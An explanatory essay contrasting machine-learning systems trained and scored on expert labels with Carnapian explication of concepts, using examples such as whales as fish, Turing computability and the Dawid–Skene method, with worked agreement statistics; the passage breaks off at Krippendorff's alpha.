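# Judging systems trained on expert judgement, and how this differs from judging an explicated concept

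## Two ways to replace an expert's judgement

An expert judgement is a verdict on a particular case by someone with recognised competence, such as a radiologist's reading of a scan, an examiner's mark for an essay, or a fishmonger's name for an animal on the slab. Experts often reach such verdicts without following any rule that they could write down. There are two different ways to get the verdicts without asking the expert each time. One is to train a computer program on the expert's past verdicts until it gives much the same ones on new cases, which computer scientists call supervised learning. The other is to write an explicit rule for what falls under the concept and apply that rule instead, which philosophers call explication.

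A trained program and an explicit rule can both start from an expert's verdicts, but people judge them by different standards. Developers usually score a trained program by how often it gives the expert's answer, so every departure counts against it. Someone who writes an explicit rule may depart from the expert on purpose, where the new concept does some job better than the old one.

### Learning from labels

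A learned system is a program whose behaviour engineers fit to examples instead of writing it out as rules. To build one that recognises tumours, they collect scans and ask radiologists to give each a verdict, called a label, of "malignant" or "healthy". The program contains many adjustable values. For each scan it produces an output, and a procedure compares that output with the label and adjusts the values slightly to bring later outputs closer to the labels. After many rounds most outputs match, even though nobody has written a definition of a tumour into the program.

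A match on those same scans proves little, since a program with enough adjustable values could memorise them. Engineers therefore divide the labelled cases beforehand. They fit the program to one part, the training set, and score it on another, the test set. (Many keep a further part, the "validation set", for choosing between versions of the program. Its name is unrelated to validity in the sense explained below.) The labels in the test set serve as the reference standard, the answers that count as correct, which machine-learning researchers usually call "ground truth". The score measures agreement, meaning how far two sources of judgement give the same verdicts on the same cases. The simplest score is a percentage, though some statistics also allow for matches by chance.

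Developers train systems on experts' labels partly because experts are scarce and their time is expensive. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, describe a project in which experienced neurologists spent hours painting regions on imaged slices of a brain so that developers could use the results to build segmentation programs. The hope behind such work is that once specialists have labelled these images, a program can take over the task.

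Experts also often cannot explain how they make their judgements. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, quotes Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell", which many people have taken as a summary of what held up early work on artificial intelligence, especially in perception. Programmers could not write the rules down because nobody had a conscious theory of the skill. A radiologist may point at the shadow that worries her and still be unable to say what separates it from a hundred harmless ones. Training on labels avoids this problem because she only has to supply verdicts. The same article raises the question of whether engineers should withhold explicit knowledge in domains where people have it. This is a fair question, because it is sometimes possible to write a rule that nobody follows today.

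Labels of this kind are less reliable than the term "ground truth" suggests. Högberg and colleagues argue that every such standard results from human decisions about whose knowledge counts, which categories to offer and how to write down the answers, and that other decisions would have produced a different standard for the same task. They object in particular to treating the expert as an oracle who is always right, or as a sensor that neutrally records what is there. Radiologists disagree about the same image, and one radiologist may read it differently the second time.

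Reliability is how consistent judgements are across raters or repetitions, whether or not they are right. Validity concerns whether a score supports the interpretation or use that people make of it, and accounts differ on what that takes. A bathroom scale that reads three kilograms too heavy every morning is reliable, and its readings are good evidence of whether its owner is losing weight but poor evidence of what she weighs. The construct is the property that people want a measurement to capture, such as her weight, the severity of a disease or the quality of an essay. Sometimes there is also a criterion, which is an outcome or independent finding used to check the judgement. For example, a tissue sample can show whether a radiologist's judgement of "malignant" was right.

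### Replacing the concept

Explication starts from a concept that people already use but find too loose for some purpose. In the classic account, *O explikaci* (1968), the Czech edition of a chapter first published in 1950, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap describes replacing a more or less inexact concept, the explicandum, with an exact, explicitly characterised one, the explicatum. For example, physics replaced the explicandum "warm" with the explicatum temperature.

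The new concept has to resemble the old one enough to replace it in the relevant contexts, but it need not cover exactly the same things. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, stresses that an explication may even reclassify cases that seemed perfectly clear beforehand. Carnap holds that because the explicandum is inexact, it makes no good sense to ask whether a proposed explicatum is correct. One can ask whether it is satisfactory, and whether it is more satisfactory than a rival. He judges this by similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity.

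A recent case comes from astronomy, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* treats it as largely unproblematic. Astronomers had recognised nine planets without a binding definition of the word. Then they found similar bodies, and it became unclear what to call them. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union defined a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Of the nine, only Pluto failed to meet this definition. A program trained on astronomers' verdicts from the 1990s would presumably have continued to classify Pluto as a planet, and its developers would have scored that answer as correct.

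### A thousand animals

Carnap's example is the word "fish". In older everyday use, he says, it meant roughly "animal living in water" and covered whales and seals. Zoologists kept the word but replaced the concept with a much narrower one, which Carnap calls "piscis" to avoid confusion. Brun shortens its definition to "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate"; the fuller version also requires gills.

In an invented example, a test set contains 970 fish in the zoologist's sense and 30 whales. Fishmongers who use the word in the old way label all 1,000 animals "fish". A classifier, a learned system that sorts cases into categories, is trained on the same fishmongers' labels for other animals. Its training set must include some land animals, such as hens and rabbits, for it to learn to distinguish fish from other animals, but the test set leaves out land animals to keep the arithmetic short. The classifier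 labels all 30 whales "fish", as the fishmongers do, but misses 15 of the 970 fish. It therefore agrees with the fishmongers on 985 animals, or 98.5%. The explicit rule picks out all 970 fish and excludes the 30 whales, so it agrees with the fishmongers on 970 animals, or 97.0%.

The rule disagrees with the expert twice as often as the classifier does, but it may still be the better concept for biology. Carnap's reason is that cold-blooded vertebrates with gills have far more other properties in common than animals that live in water do, so zoologists can state more generalisations about the narrower group. For example, someone who knows only that an animal lives in water cannot tell whether it suckles its young.

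Carnap points out that zoologists could have kept whales and seals in the concept and still defined it just as exactly. That wider rule would score 100% on the thousand animals. Zoologists chose the narrower concept because they expected it to be more fruitful.

| Method | Fish called "fish" (of 970) | Whales called "fish" (of 30) | Agreement with fishmongers | Agreement with zoologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
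| Classifier trained on fishmongers | 955 | 30 | 98.5% | 95.5% |
| Narrow rule ("piscis") | 970 | 0 | 97.0% | 100% |
| Wider rule that keeps whales | 970 | 30 | 100% | 97.0% |

The last column replaces the fishmongers' labels with labels from zoologists who apply the narrow rule. That rule's score of 100% is not evidence in its favour, because the rule is being checked against itself. But the order of the three methods changes completely depending on whose labels are used, and we can't decide whose to use by calculating from the table.

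### Fifteen errors and thirty whales

Almost everyone would agree that the 15 disagreements about fish are errors. A classifier that fails to label a herring as a fish is wrong, and the mistake serves nobody's purposes. The 30 disagreements about whales seem to be of a different sort, yet each of the 45 lowers the score by the same tenth of a percentage point. Why are the 15 disagreements errors and the 30 not?

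One could reply that the fishmongers were wrong about whales and the rule corrects them. Experts make two kinds of error that matter here, random and shared. A tired fishmonger who calls a cod a haddock makes a random error. Random errors vary from one judgement to the next, so they tend to cancel when several people's judgements are averaged. If all the fishmongers learned from the same handbook and it swaps two species, they share an error, and averaging will not remove it. The fishmongers all agree about whales, so if they are wrong, their error is a shared one.

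Carnap argues that calling a whale a fish was correct if "fish" meant roughly "animal living in water". He expressly denies that zoology refuted an old belief that whales are fish. In his view, zoologists changed a rule of language, motivated by discoveries about the animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, likewise presents the reclassification of whales as useful for biological research, and adds that no explicandum has a single "correct" explicatum. A criterion is of limited help here, because dissection can show that a whale has lungs and no gills but not that gills ought to decide what people call a fish.

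It is also unclear whether the new rule was an improvement. In *Are Whales Fish?*, the philosopher of science John Dupré doubts that "fish" is a scientific term in any serious sense. He notes that a shark and a salmon are barely more closely related to each other than either is to a lamprey, so biology has little reason to group just these animals together. The definition also fails to fit some animals that its users want it to cover. Some tuna keep their bodies as much as 20 degrees warmer than their surroundings, and one lungfish gets only a tenth of its oxygen from water through its gills. The invented example assumed that all 970 fish satisfied the rule. If some had been warm-bodied tuna, applying the rule literally would have excluded them along with the whales, which few zoologists would have considered an improvement.

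Dupré concedes that whales are not fish today, but only because educated speakers no longer call them fish. He considers this the only relevant evidence, and decisive. On his view, agreement with competent speakers would be the only test of a rule for an ordinary word like "fish", so the 30 whales would have counted against the narrow rule for as long as speakers called them fish. His point about ancestry does not fully refute Carnap's argument, which requires only that animals under the narrow concept have more in common than water-dwelling animals in general. But it does show that the claim "better for biology" needs a defence, and that having an exact rule does not provide one. Other purposes, such as taxation, may call for yet another boundary. Dupré mentions a nineteenth-century New York court case about whether whale oil was subject to a tax on fish oil.

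The same uncertainty arises when developers train and evaluate a system on human labels but want it to surpass the people who supplied them, which Högberg and colleagues call a conundrum. Suppose a program flags a tumour that every radiologist on the panel overlooked. If the panel's labels are the reference standard, the program's answer counts as an error, as the classifier's did for the herring. A later tissue sample could show that the program was right. No such test is available for the whales, and it is not obvious what would serve as one for an essay mark or a moral verdict.

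## How an explicated concept is made and assessed

Dissecting a whale cannot settle whether people ought to count it as a fish, so a new boundary for a concept has to be defended in some other way. Carnap set out a method in the first chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), then applied it to the concept of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. His method is to clarify the old concept, state rules for a new one, and judge the new one by four criteria.

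### Clarifying, then replacing

The explicandum is inexact, so nobody can start by defining it exactly. Carnap asks only for an informal explanation, with examples of uses the speaker does and does not have in mind. Pinder (2017), in *Does Experimental Philosophy Have a Role to Play in Carnapian Explication?*, repeats Carnap's example of salt. Chemists use "salt" for a large class of compounds and cooks use it for table salt, so someone who wants to explicate the cook's concept should say so before offering a definition. Carnap complained that philosophers often ask "What is X?" and start looking for an answer without checking that X is clear enough to investigate.

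The second step is to introduce the explicatum by explicit rules, stated in the concepts of the theory in which it will be used. For table salt the explicatum is sodium chloride, and chemistry already has the concepts of sodium and chloride. Carnap prefers a definition but also allows other ways of fixing a term's use, such as axioms. People can keep using the old concept elsewhere, for example, as Pinder notes, when they ask for salt at dinner.

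Brun expands these two steps into a longer recipe. His main addition is to state beforehand what the new concept is for and what it must get right. He illustrates this with the Mohs scale, which mineralogists use to rank minerals by hardness. They want a ranking that covers all minerals and helps to identify them, and they will give up fine distinctions to get it. Diamond should come out harder than most minerals, and talc should not come out hard at all. If mineral A is harder than mineral B, then B must not be harder than A, and if B is also harder than C, then A must be harder than C. These requirements come before the rule itself, which is that A is harder than B if A scratches B and leaves a visible mark.

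The rule has a flaw, because some minerals resist scratching more in one direction than in another. Feldspar will scratch a crystal of kyanite along its length but not across it, so which mineral is harder depends on the direction of the scratch. Brun thinks this is a minor fault in a test that is so easy to use and applies so widely. But he says that any explication of hardness on which diamonds are soft has failed. An explication may therefore overrule ordinary judgement about some cases but not others, depending on the purpose of the new concept.

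### The four criteria

Similarity to the old concept is the most disputed of Carnap's four criteria, and it is easier to discuss once exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity are clear.

Exactness means that the rules for using the concept are explicit enough to connect it with the other concepts of a science. Carnap later relaxed this and asked only that the explicatum be more exact than the explicandum, which even careful ordinary English can achieve. Brun distinguishes several problems that Carnap treats together. He says that a concept fails outright if it is ambiguous or leads to contradictions, whereas vagueness is a matter of degree. He also thinks the new concept need only be no vaguer than the old one, because zoologists would have had good reason to adopt their narrower concept of fish even if it had been just as vague.

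A concept can be exact without being useful to a theory. The legal definition of adulthood as starting at 18 is exact, and courts need it, but nobody expects to discover generalisations about people who have just turned 18. Carnap calls a concept fruitful if it helps people formulate many universal statements, which are laws for an empirical concept and theorems for a logical one.

Shepherd and Justus (2015), in *X-Phi and Carnapian Explication*, point out that counting theorems cannot measure fruitfulness in logic, because almost any system of axioms yields infinitely many theorems and a contradictory system yields every statement. What the theorems are about also matters. Carnap's measure also gives no guidance on concepts about how people ought to reason, since a rule for revising beliefs is not a law that describes how people behave. For these concepts, Shepherd and Justus suggest looking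 at what happens to someone who reasons with them. Suppose a person believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and to degree 0.6 that it will not, and treats these numbers as fair prices for bets. She pays 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and another 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it stays dry. She has spent £1.20 and will get back exactly £1 either way. An explication of "degree of belief" that allowed this would be unfruitful because people who followed it would defeat their own ends.

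Simplicity applies to both the definition of the concept and the laws in which it appears. Carnap ranks simplicity below the other three criteria and uses it mainly to choose between candidates that meet those criteria about equally well.

An explicatum has to meet each criterion to a sufficient degree, but Carnap does not say what degree is sufficient, and Brun doubts that anyone could. Brun knows of no exact way to decide, for example, how much similarity to give up for a given gain in fruitfulness, so people have to use their judgement. An explicit rule may replace an expert's judgement about cases, but deciding whether the rule is a good one takes further judgement.

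### Two kinds of stability

These criteria can favour different concepts for different purposes, so one concept may have several adequate explicata. *Carnap on concept determination* (Justus, 2011) gives an example from ecology. Biologists long spoke of a "balance of nature" without saying precisely what it was. They now have at least two exact concepts of the stability of an ecological community.

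One comes from the mathematics of changing systems and bears the name of the mathematician Lyapunov. Let x(t) list the abundance of each species at time t, and let x* be a state of equilibrium. The equilibrium is stable if, for every distance ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that a community which starts within δ of x* stays within ε of it at all later times. In plainer terms, a small enough disturbance has only small effects. The other concept, which the ecologist David Tilman proposed in 1999, is a number that anyone can calculate from repeated measurements of biomass, the total mass of each species:

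stability = (sum of the species' mean biomasses) ÷ √(sum of their variances + sum of their covariances)

The covariances show whether species rise and fall together, and the sum counts each pair twice. Take two species, each with a mean of 50 and a variance of 100. If they rise and fall exactly together, their covariance is 100, the expression under the root is 400, and the stability is 100 ÷ 20 = 5. If one tends to do well when the other does badly, with a covariance of −50, the expression is 100 and the stability is 100 ÷ 10 = 10.

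The two concepts can lead to opposite judgements about the same grassland. A grassland that storms keep disturbing may satisfy Lyapunov's definition but score low on Tilman's measure. Another may score high because it barely changes for years while nothing disturbs it, then collapse after the first slight disturbance. According to Justus, Lyapunov's concept connects ecology with a well-developed mathematical theory but requires either an accurate model of the community, which ecologists usually lack, or observations over an unlimited time. Tilman's, he says, is easy to measure but ignores how a community responds to disturbance. He considers that response indispensable to the idea of stability, so he thinks the measure may fail the criterion of similarity.

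Two ecologists who disagree about a grassland may therefore each be right by their own concept. If a third ecologist trained a program on a mixture of their judgements, she would have trouble saying what it measured.

### Which criterion matters most

Carnap never ranks similarity, exactness and fruitfulness against each other, and his readers disagree about what he intended. *Broadening Explication*, a doctoral thesis from Lund (Österblom 2025), reviews their answers. Jonah Schupbach reads Carnap as putting fruitfulness above similarity, so that an explicatum should be as similar to the old concept as fruitfulness allows. Catarina Dutilh Novaes and Erich Reck call fruitfulness the most significant requirement and think exactness is valuable only where it serves fruitfulness. Erik Olsson instead holds that a good explication meets all of Carnap's four requirements as fully as possible together,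 with weights that depend on the purpose. For example, someone programming a computer may need a very exact concept of knowledge, while another inquirer can manage with a rougher one if it proves fruitful.

Österblom argues that much of this debate confuses the immediate purpose of an explication, which is to get a more useful concept that is similar enough to the old one, with the ultimate purpose, which is to gain knowledge with it. Those who rank exactness below fruitfulness argue that nobody wants exactness for its own sake. Österblom replies that the same is true of a large stock of universal statements, which people want for prediction and explanation, and that exactness helps with those too. He adds that established sciences can take exactness for granted, while philosophy and the younger sciences need to insist on it, though they should settle for less than Carnap demanded.

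His reply answers the argument he is addressing, but it doesn't show that the two criteria deserve equal weight, because two means to the same end can contribute very unequally to it. Exactness cannot explain why whales were excluded from the concept of fish, since the wider rule that included them was just as exact. With a concept like "democratic", which Österblom explicates later in the thesis, scholars may well need to agree on an explicit rule before they can test whether any generalisation about democracies holds. Olsson's view that the weights vary with the purpose fits both cases better than a fixed ranking does.

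### What similarity requires

Brun argues that similarity depends on whether people can use the new concept in the relevant cases, however many or few those are. Carnap says that people should be able to use the explicatum "in most cases" in which they have used the explicandum, and Brun finds "most" misleading. Carnap's wording seems to invite measuring similarity as developers score a classifier, by the share of cases on which the old concept and the new one agree.

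Carnap considers several stricter conditions and rejects them all. One would require the two concepts to agree on every clear case and differ only on borderline ones, but whales were clear cases of the everyday concept of fish, and the scientific concept excludes them. Another would let the new concept be narrower than the old one but never wider. Carnap rejects it because scientific concepts often include extreme cases that the everyday concept leaves out, as when a physicist counts zero as a velocity.

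Brun uses the number two to show that an explicated concept need not share any cases with the ordinary concept it replaces. Mathematicians can build the whole numbers out of sets, starting with the empty set ∅ as zero. In Ernst Zermelo's version, each later number is the set whose only member is the number before it, so one is {∅} and two is {{∅}}. In John von Neumann's version, each number is the set of all the numbers before it, so two is {∅, {∅}}. The number two cannot be both of these different sets, so at least one version must pick out something that the ordinary concept of two never applied to. Arithmetic still works equally well with either version, because each gives an endless series of distinct objects with a first member and a definite next one after each.

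Brun explains similarity in terms of use. Anyone proposing a new concept has to specify the contexts and purposes for which people should be able to use it in place of the old one. Some projects require the two concepts to agree on every case, while others allow a good deal of reclassification. A percentage of agreement may be evidence that a concept is similar enough for a given purpose, but it cannot define similarity.

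### Computability and berries

One of the closest matches between an old concept and a new one comes from mathematics. David Hilbert asked for a method that would decide, for any formula of elementary logic, whether it is valid, meaning true under every interpretation. Someone who found such a method could present it, and others could check it with only a loose idea of what a method is. But proving that no such method exists requires a claim about all possible methods, and to make that claim one needs to know what counts as a method.

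The explicandum is effective calculability. A function on the whole numbers is effectively calculable if a person with pencil and paper could work out its value for any given number by following a finite list of instructions, without ingenuity. To clarify this, we should add that the person has unlimited time, paper and patience. Addition, multiplication and testing whether a number is prime are clear cases. The instruction "Write down whatever number comes into your head" clearly doesn't qualify, because two people following it could get different answers.

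In 1936 Alan Turing proposed an explicatum. He imagined a machine with an endless tape divided into squares, each blank or marked with one of finitely many symbols. The machine scans one square at a time and is always in one of finitely many internal states. A table specifies what the machine writes, whether it moves left or right, and which state it enters next for each combination of state and scanned symbol. A function f is Turing computable if some machine of this kind, when started with any number n on its tape, stops after finitely many steps with f(n) on the tape.

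Turing arrived at his definition of calculability by analysing what a human clerk does when calculating, not by collecting functions that mathematicians considered calculable and looking for a rule that fitted them. A clerk can distinguish only a limited number of symbols, can see only a small part of the page at a glance, and has only finitely many states of mind that affect the next step. The philosopher Matteo De Benedetto divides explications of effective calculability into three steps instead of Carnap's two. The analysis of the clerk does seem to be a separate step, since it is more definite than the everyday idea of a method but is not yet a mathematical definition.

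The match is very good. Every function that people agree they can calculate by rule has turned out to be Turing computable. Alonzo Church and Kurt Gödel gave definitions that look nothing like Turing's, and mathematicians proved that all three cover the same functions. This does not prove that the match is perfect, since the three definitions could share an omission, just as experts can share an error. But Turing's analysis of the clerk is an independent reason to think that the definitions have no such omission.

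The new concept also allowed proofs that nobody could have given with the old one. Each machine has a finite table, so one can number all the machines. Suppose that some machine H could determine, for every n, whether machine n eventually stops when it starts with its own number on the tape. Then one could build a machine D that runs H on n, then runs for ever if H determines that machine n stops, and stops if H determines that it never does. D has a number too, say d. If D starts with d on its tape, it stops exactly if it does not stop, which is impossible, so H cannot exist. Church and Turing used arguments of this kind to show that Hilbert's method does not exist either.

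Even this explicatum has some surprising consequences. Let f(n) be 1 for every n if some unsolved conjecture is true, and 0 for every n if it is false. This function is Turing computable because it is one of two constant functions, and a trivial machine computes each of them. Nobody knows which machine computes f, but mathematicians accept the result because the definition requires only that such a machine exist.

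The biological concept of "berry" departs much further from intuition. Brun notes that it excludes blackberries and strawberries and includes aubergines and bananas. Botanists classify fruits by how they develop from the flower, which groups bananas with grapes but not with strawberries. An agreement score against greengrocers' labels would be very low. That would not bother a botanist, but a cook who had asked for berries could fairly complain that the botanist was talking about something else.

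### Changing the subject

The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson turned the cook's complaint into a general objection in a 1963 volume on Carnap's philosophy, to which Carnap wrote replies. He thought that philosophical puzzles arise from concepts people already have, such as knowledge or personal identity, and that a philosopher should resolve them by describing how those concepts work, much as a grammarian sets out rules that speakers follow but cannot state. In Strawson's view, someone who supplies a more exact concept instead has changed the subject and left the puzzle unsolved. He compared this to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart.

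Carnap replied that a language is a tool. He compared ordinary language to a pocketknife, which is useful for many purposes but too crude for others. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses a microtome, an instrument made for cutting them, and nobody accuses her of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife correctly. Eric Loomis and Cory Juhl later objected that seeing how a microtome works does not help somebody who is having trouble with a pocketknife in ordinary circumstances.

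Justus defends Carnap by separating two goals. If the goal is to describe the concepts people have, Strawson's method is relevant, though linguists and psychologists study the same thing and may do it better. Carnap's first step allows for such work, and he accepted that clarification alone may clear up some confusions. If the goal is better concepts for finding out about the world, Justus sees no reason to defer to intuition. Philosophers' intuitions conflict, and intuitions also differ between cultures. Nobody has explained how they could be a reliable guide to anything beyond the thinker's own concepts, the way optics and physiology explain why eyesight is a reliable guide to what is in front of us. Justus would send the man with the pocketknife to a dictionary. If that does not help, the man is probably expecting more of the concept than it can provide.

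Computability is a useful test of both sides because Hilbert asked his question using the old concept. If Turing had chosen a narrower explicatum, such as the functions that a machine can compute on a tape of some fixed length, he could still have proved that no machine of that kind decides validity. But Hilbert could have answered that he had asked about methods in general, and it would not have helped Turing to reply that the narrower concept was a better tool. Turing's theorem answers Hilbert's question only because the two concepts match so closely. Strawson's objection is therefore strong whenever people want an answer to a question they asked using the old concept. It is much weaker against the zoologists, who wanted to know which animals have most in common, not what fishmongers meant by "fish". Brun similarly grants the objection where the old concept is itself the subject of the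 inquiry. Elsewhere he relies on similarity conditions, set case by case, to keep an explication on its subject.

Justus's appeal to the record of science is persuasive about which concepts biologists should use. It is less persuasive about philosophical puzzles, because the successes he cites are mostly scientific and do not show that explication has done better than Strawson's method on the problems Strawson cared about. The dictionary is also little help to some people. A juror who has to decide whether a defendant acted intentionally may know the dictionary definition and still not know how to decide a hard case, and she isn't free to replace the word with a better one.

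### Surveys of ordinary judgement

Experimental philosophers study judgements like the juror's by describing cases to people and asking what they think. In an early and much-discussed study, Joshua Knobe found that most people judge that an agent brought about a bad side effect intentionally, but that he did not bring about a good one intentionally. Later studies showed that the order of the questions affects the answers, and that a significant minority of people show no such asymmetry. Should results like these constrain an explication of "intentional"?

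Shepherd and Justus give surveys a limited role, which they call explication preparation. Surveys can show where a concept is vague, whether one word covers several concepts, what biases people's judgements, and how the concept is connected with others. But the results do not determine what the new concept should be, which depends partly on the aims of the theory. "Innate" shows how this might work. Paul Griffiths and colleagues asked people how far they agreed that various traits were innate, using all eight combinations of three features: whether the trait is hard to change, whether it is typical of the species, and whether it is something the animal is supposed to develop. The first two influenced the answers strongly and the third less so. In living things, traits often have some of these features without the others. Shepherd and Justus conclude that an explication that tried to preserve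 all three features and the links between them would probably be unfruitful. The survey is useful here because it shows biologists which features they may want to separate.

Pinder doubts that this preparation makes much difference. He says that explicators start from a theoretical need and construct a concept to meet it, rather than going through the contents of an old concept and deciding what to keep. The serious difficulties they face, he thinks, are theoretical, and they will discover these by knowing the field. When astronomers redefined "planet", they looked for properties that would help them group bodies in a principled way, and they didn't need a survey of what people would call a planet.

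This describes the astronomers fairly, but Pinder overstates the point when he says that the explicator never evaluates the content of the old concept. In Brun's recipe, the explicator decides early on which functions of the old concept to preserve. Someone who believed that "innate" stood for a single property might easily get that decision wrong, and knowing the field might not help if her colleagues believed it too. How often surveys reveal something that specialists had missed is an empirical question, and both sides rely on a handful of examples.

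Pinder has a different use for surveys. He proposes that uptake, meaning adoption by the researchers a concept is designed for, can be part of what makes the concept fruitful. His example is biological fitness. According to the philosopher Philip Kitcher, biologists in the field measure fitness by counting offspring, while philosophers have spent decades devising more refined definitions that most biologists ignore. Pinder argues that a shared concept helps researchers communicate and build on each other's results, so a definition that nobody adopts lacks that benefit. Researchers are more likely to adopt a concept if it keeps what they regard as central to the old one, and surveying them can show what that is.

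Pinder's proposal seems to conflict with Österblom's distinction between purposes. Österblom argues that the explicator may not control whether a concept eventually contributes to knowledge, and he therefore excludes this from the criteria. Actual adoption seems to be outside her control in the same way. Pinder leaves open whether uptake should mean actual adoption or only its likelihood, which the explicator could estimate in advance.

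On either version, agreement with experts still matters in assessing an explicit rule, but for a different reason than when developers score a classifier by it. The explicator consults biologists' judgements as a toolmaker consults the people who will use the tool, without having to assume that their present verdicts are correct. Biologists might also adopt a poor definition because it suits their habits. Pinder allows for this, since he doubts that uptake is ever enough by itself to make a concept fruitful.

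## How expert judgements become a reference standard

Developers who score a learned system against experts' labels assume, at least during scoring, that the experts' present verdicts are correct, whereas someone explicating a concept can consult biologists without assuming this. To produce these labels, somebody has to choose cases and experts, write instructions, collect verdicts, and combine the verdicts on each case into one label. Each step loses information that nobody can recover from the finished labels.

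### From cases to verdicts

The choice of cases limits what any expert can contribute. Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, used a language model to sort 18,707 health questions from six public test sets. Only 5.5% of the questions were about managing a chronic disease, although chronic conditions are the main reason for 39% of visits to doctors' offices in the United States. Just 73 questions mentioned suicidal thoughts. Developers can learn very little from expert labels on these questions about how a system responds to a suicidal user, however good the experts are.

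Choosing particular experts leaves out everyone else's judgement. Högberg and colleagues note that developers may prefer labels from elite hospitals, whose doctors may share habits that doctors elsewhere lack.

Written instructions then fix the categories. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Mushroom* (1987), a widely used data set, covers 8,124 hypothetical mushrooms from 23 species, with verdicts from a field guide. The guide described each species as definitely edible, definitely poisonous, or of unknown edibility and not recommended. Whoever prepared the data merged the unknown species with the poisonous ones. That is sensible for someone deciding what to eat, but a researcher studying which mushrooms contain poison can no longer tell the two groups apart. Högberg and colleagues, who use this example, say nobody knows how many published results would have been different with all three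 categories.

The data set's original documentation, *Mushroom Database*, includes the short rule that a mushroom is edible if it smells of almond, anise or nothing and its spores are not green. The rule matches 99.41% of the labels, with 48 errors. This is consistent with the field guide's statement that no simple rule determines edibility, because the rule only has to fit these labels for these 23 species. Where the guide's verdict was "unknown", the label "poisonous" came from a decision about how to prepare the data, so a rule that matches it has not matched a mushroom expert's finding.

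Merging categories can also make a system look better. Högberg and colleagues describe a program that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy. Its developers regrouped the same pixels into 5 broader types and trained a new program, which reached 92%. The better set of labels depends on the use, since someone choosing a landing site may need a distinction that the broader types remove.

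Experts should then judge the cases without seeing each other's verdicts. If they confer first, one persuasive colleague's mistake can spread to the whole panel, and their agreement is then little evidence that the verdict is correct. A form that records only the verdict also loses the expert's doubts, because a radiologist who is almost certain and one who is barely persuaded both tick "malignant".

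### Combining the verdicts

The simplest way to combine verdicts is a majority vote. If five radiologists vote 5–0 on one scan and 3–2 on another, both scans get the same label, which doesn't record the two dissenting votes. Averaging scores also hides disagreement, since ratings of 3, 3 and 3 have the same average as 1, 3 and 5.

Another way is adjudication, in which the experts discuss the cases they disagree about or a senior colleague decides. This works well for catching oversights, such as a shadow that everyone can see once somebody points it out. But it replaces independent verdicts with a joint one, and a junior expert may defer to a senior one who is wrong.

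Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a statistical method for cases where nobody knows the true answer. Each rater has a table of error rates, which gives the probability of each verdict for each true category. Let p(k) be the share of cases that truly belong to category k, and let πᵣ(k, j) be the probability that rater r answers j when the truth is k. If the raters' verdicts on a case are x₁, x₂ and so on, then

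P(truth is k, given the verdicts) ∝ p(k) × π₁(k, x₁) × π₂(k, x₂) × …

where "∝" means that one still has to divide by the total over all categories, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Neither the error rates nor the true categories are known at the start, so the method estimates them alternately. *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) describes the usual procedure. The procedure takes the majority vote as a first guess and counts how often each rater disagrees with it. These counts give error rates, which the formula uses to revise the guess, and the cycle repeats until the estimates stabilise.

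Suppose half of all scans are malignant. Anna and Ben are each right about 60% of the time and Carla about 95%, on malignant and healthy scans alike. Anna and Ben call a scan malignant, and Carla calls it healthy. A majority vote would label it malignant. With the formula, the figure for "malignant" is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.018 and the figure for "healthy" is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.152. (The shares of malignant and healthy scans are equal, so they cancel out.) The probability that the scan is malignant is 0.018 ÷ 0.170, or about 11%.

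How could anyone discover that Carla is the best of the three without knowing the answers? The evidence is in who agrees with whom. Anna and Ben agree on 52% of scans, because both are right about 36% and both wrong about 16%. Each of them agrees with Carla on 59%. If two raters with accuracies a and b make their errors independently, they agree at a rate of ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), which rearranges to

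2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

The left-hand side is 0.04 for Anna and Ben, and 0.18 for each of them with Carla. If c is Carla's accuracy, then (2c − 1)² = 0.18 × 0.18 ÷ 0.04 = 0.81, so c is either 0.95 or 0.05. If it were 0.05, all three raters would be wrong more often than right, so choosing 0.95 requires assuming that they aren't.

Researchers have applied the method to anaesthetists' ratings of patients and dentists' ratings of teeth, as *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* illustrates. *BayesPath* (2026) tests an adapted version on tissue slides whose true labels are known. The "rater" is a program that labels each slide several times from different views. Without using the true labels, the adapted method identified the program's main mistakes, such as labelling heart as muscle.

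The method assumes that the raters' verdicts are independent given the true label, as *Crowdsourcing Without People* (2025) states explicitly. If Anna and Ben learned the same mistake from the same teacher, they will agree with each other too often, and the method will overrate them and underrate Carla. The method would not have helped with the fishmongers, because they agreed about whales. It also assumes that every case has one true category, so a rater who applies a different standard from the rest of the panel appears to have a high error rate.

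### Measuring agreement

Before combining verdicts, it is worth checking how far the experts agree. Raw percentages can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose that two experts judge 100 cases as follows:

| | Expert B: positive | Expert B: negative |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert A: positive** | 10 | 10 |
| **Expert A: negative** | 10 | 70 |

They agree on 80 cases, so the observed agreement is 0.80. But each calls only 20 cases positive, and two people who handed out 20 positives at random would also agree often. They would both say "positive" with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and both say "negative" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which makes the chance agreement 0.68. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the experts achieve:

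κ = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. The low value here reflects real disagreement about which cases were positive. Of the 30 cases that at least one expert called positive, the experts agreed on only 10. If each had called half the cases positive and they had still agreed on 80 cases, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.60. Kappas from sets with different proportions of positives are therefore hard to compare.

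Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

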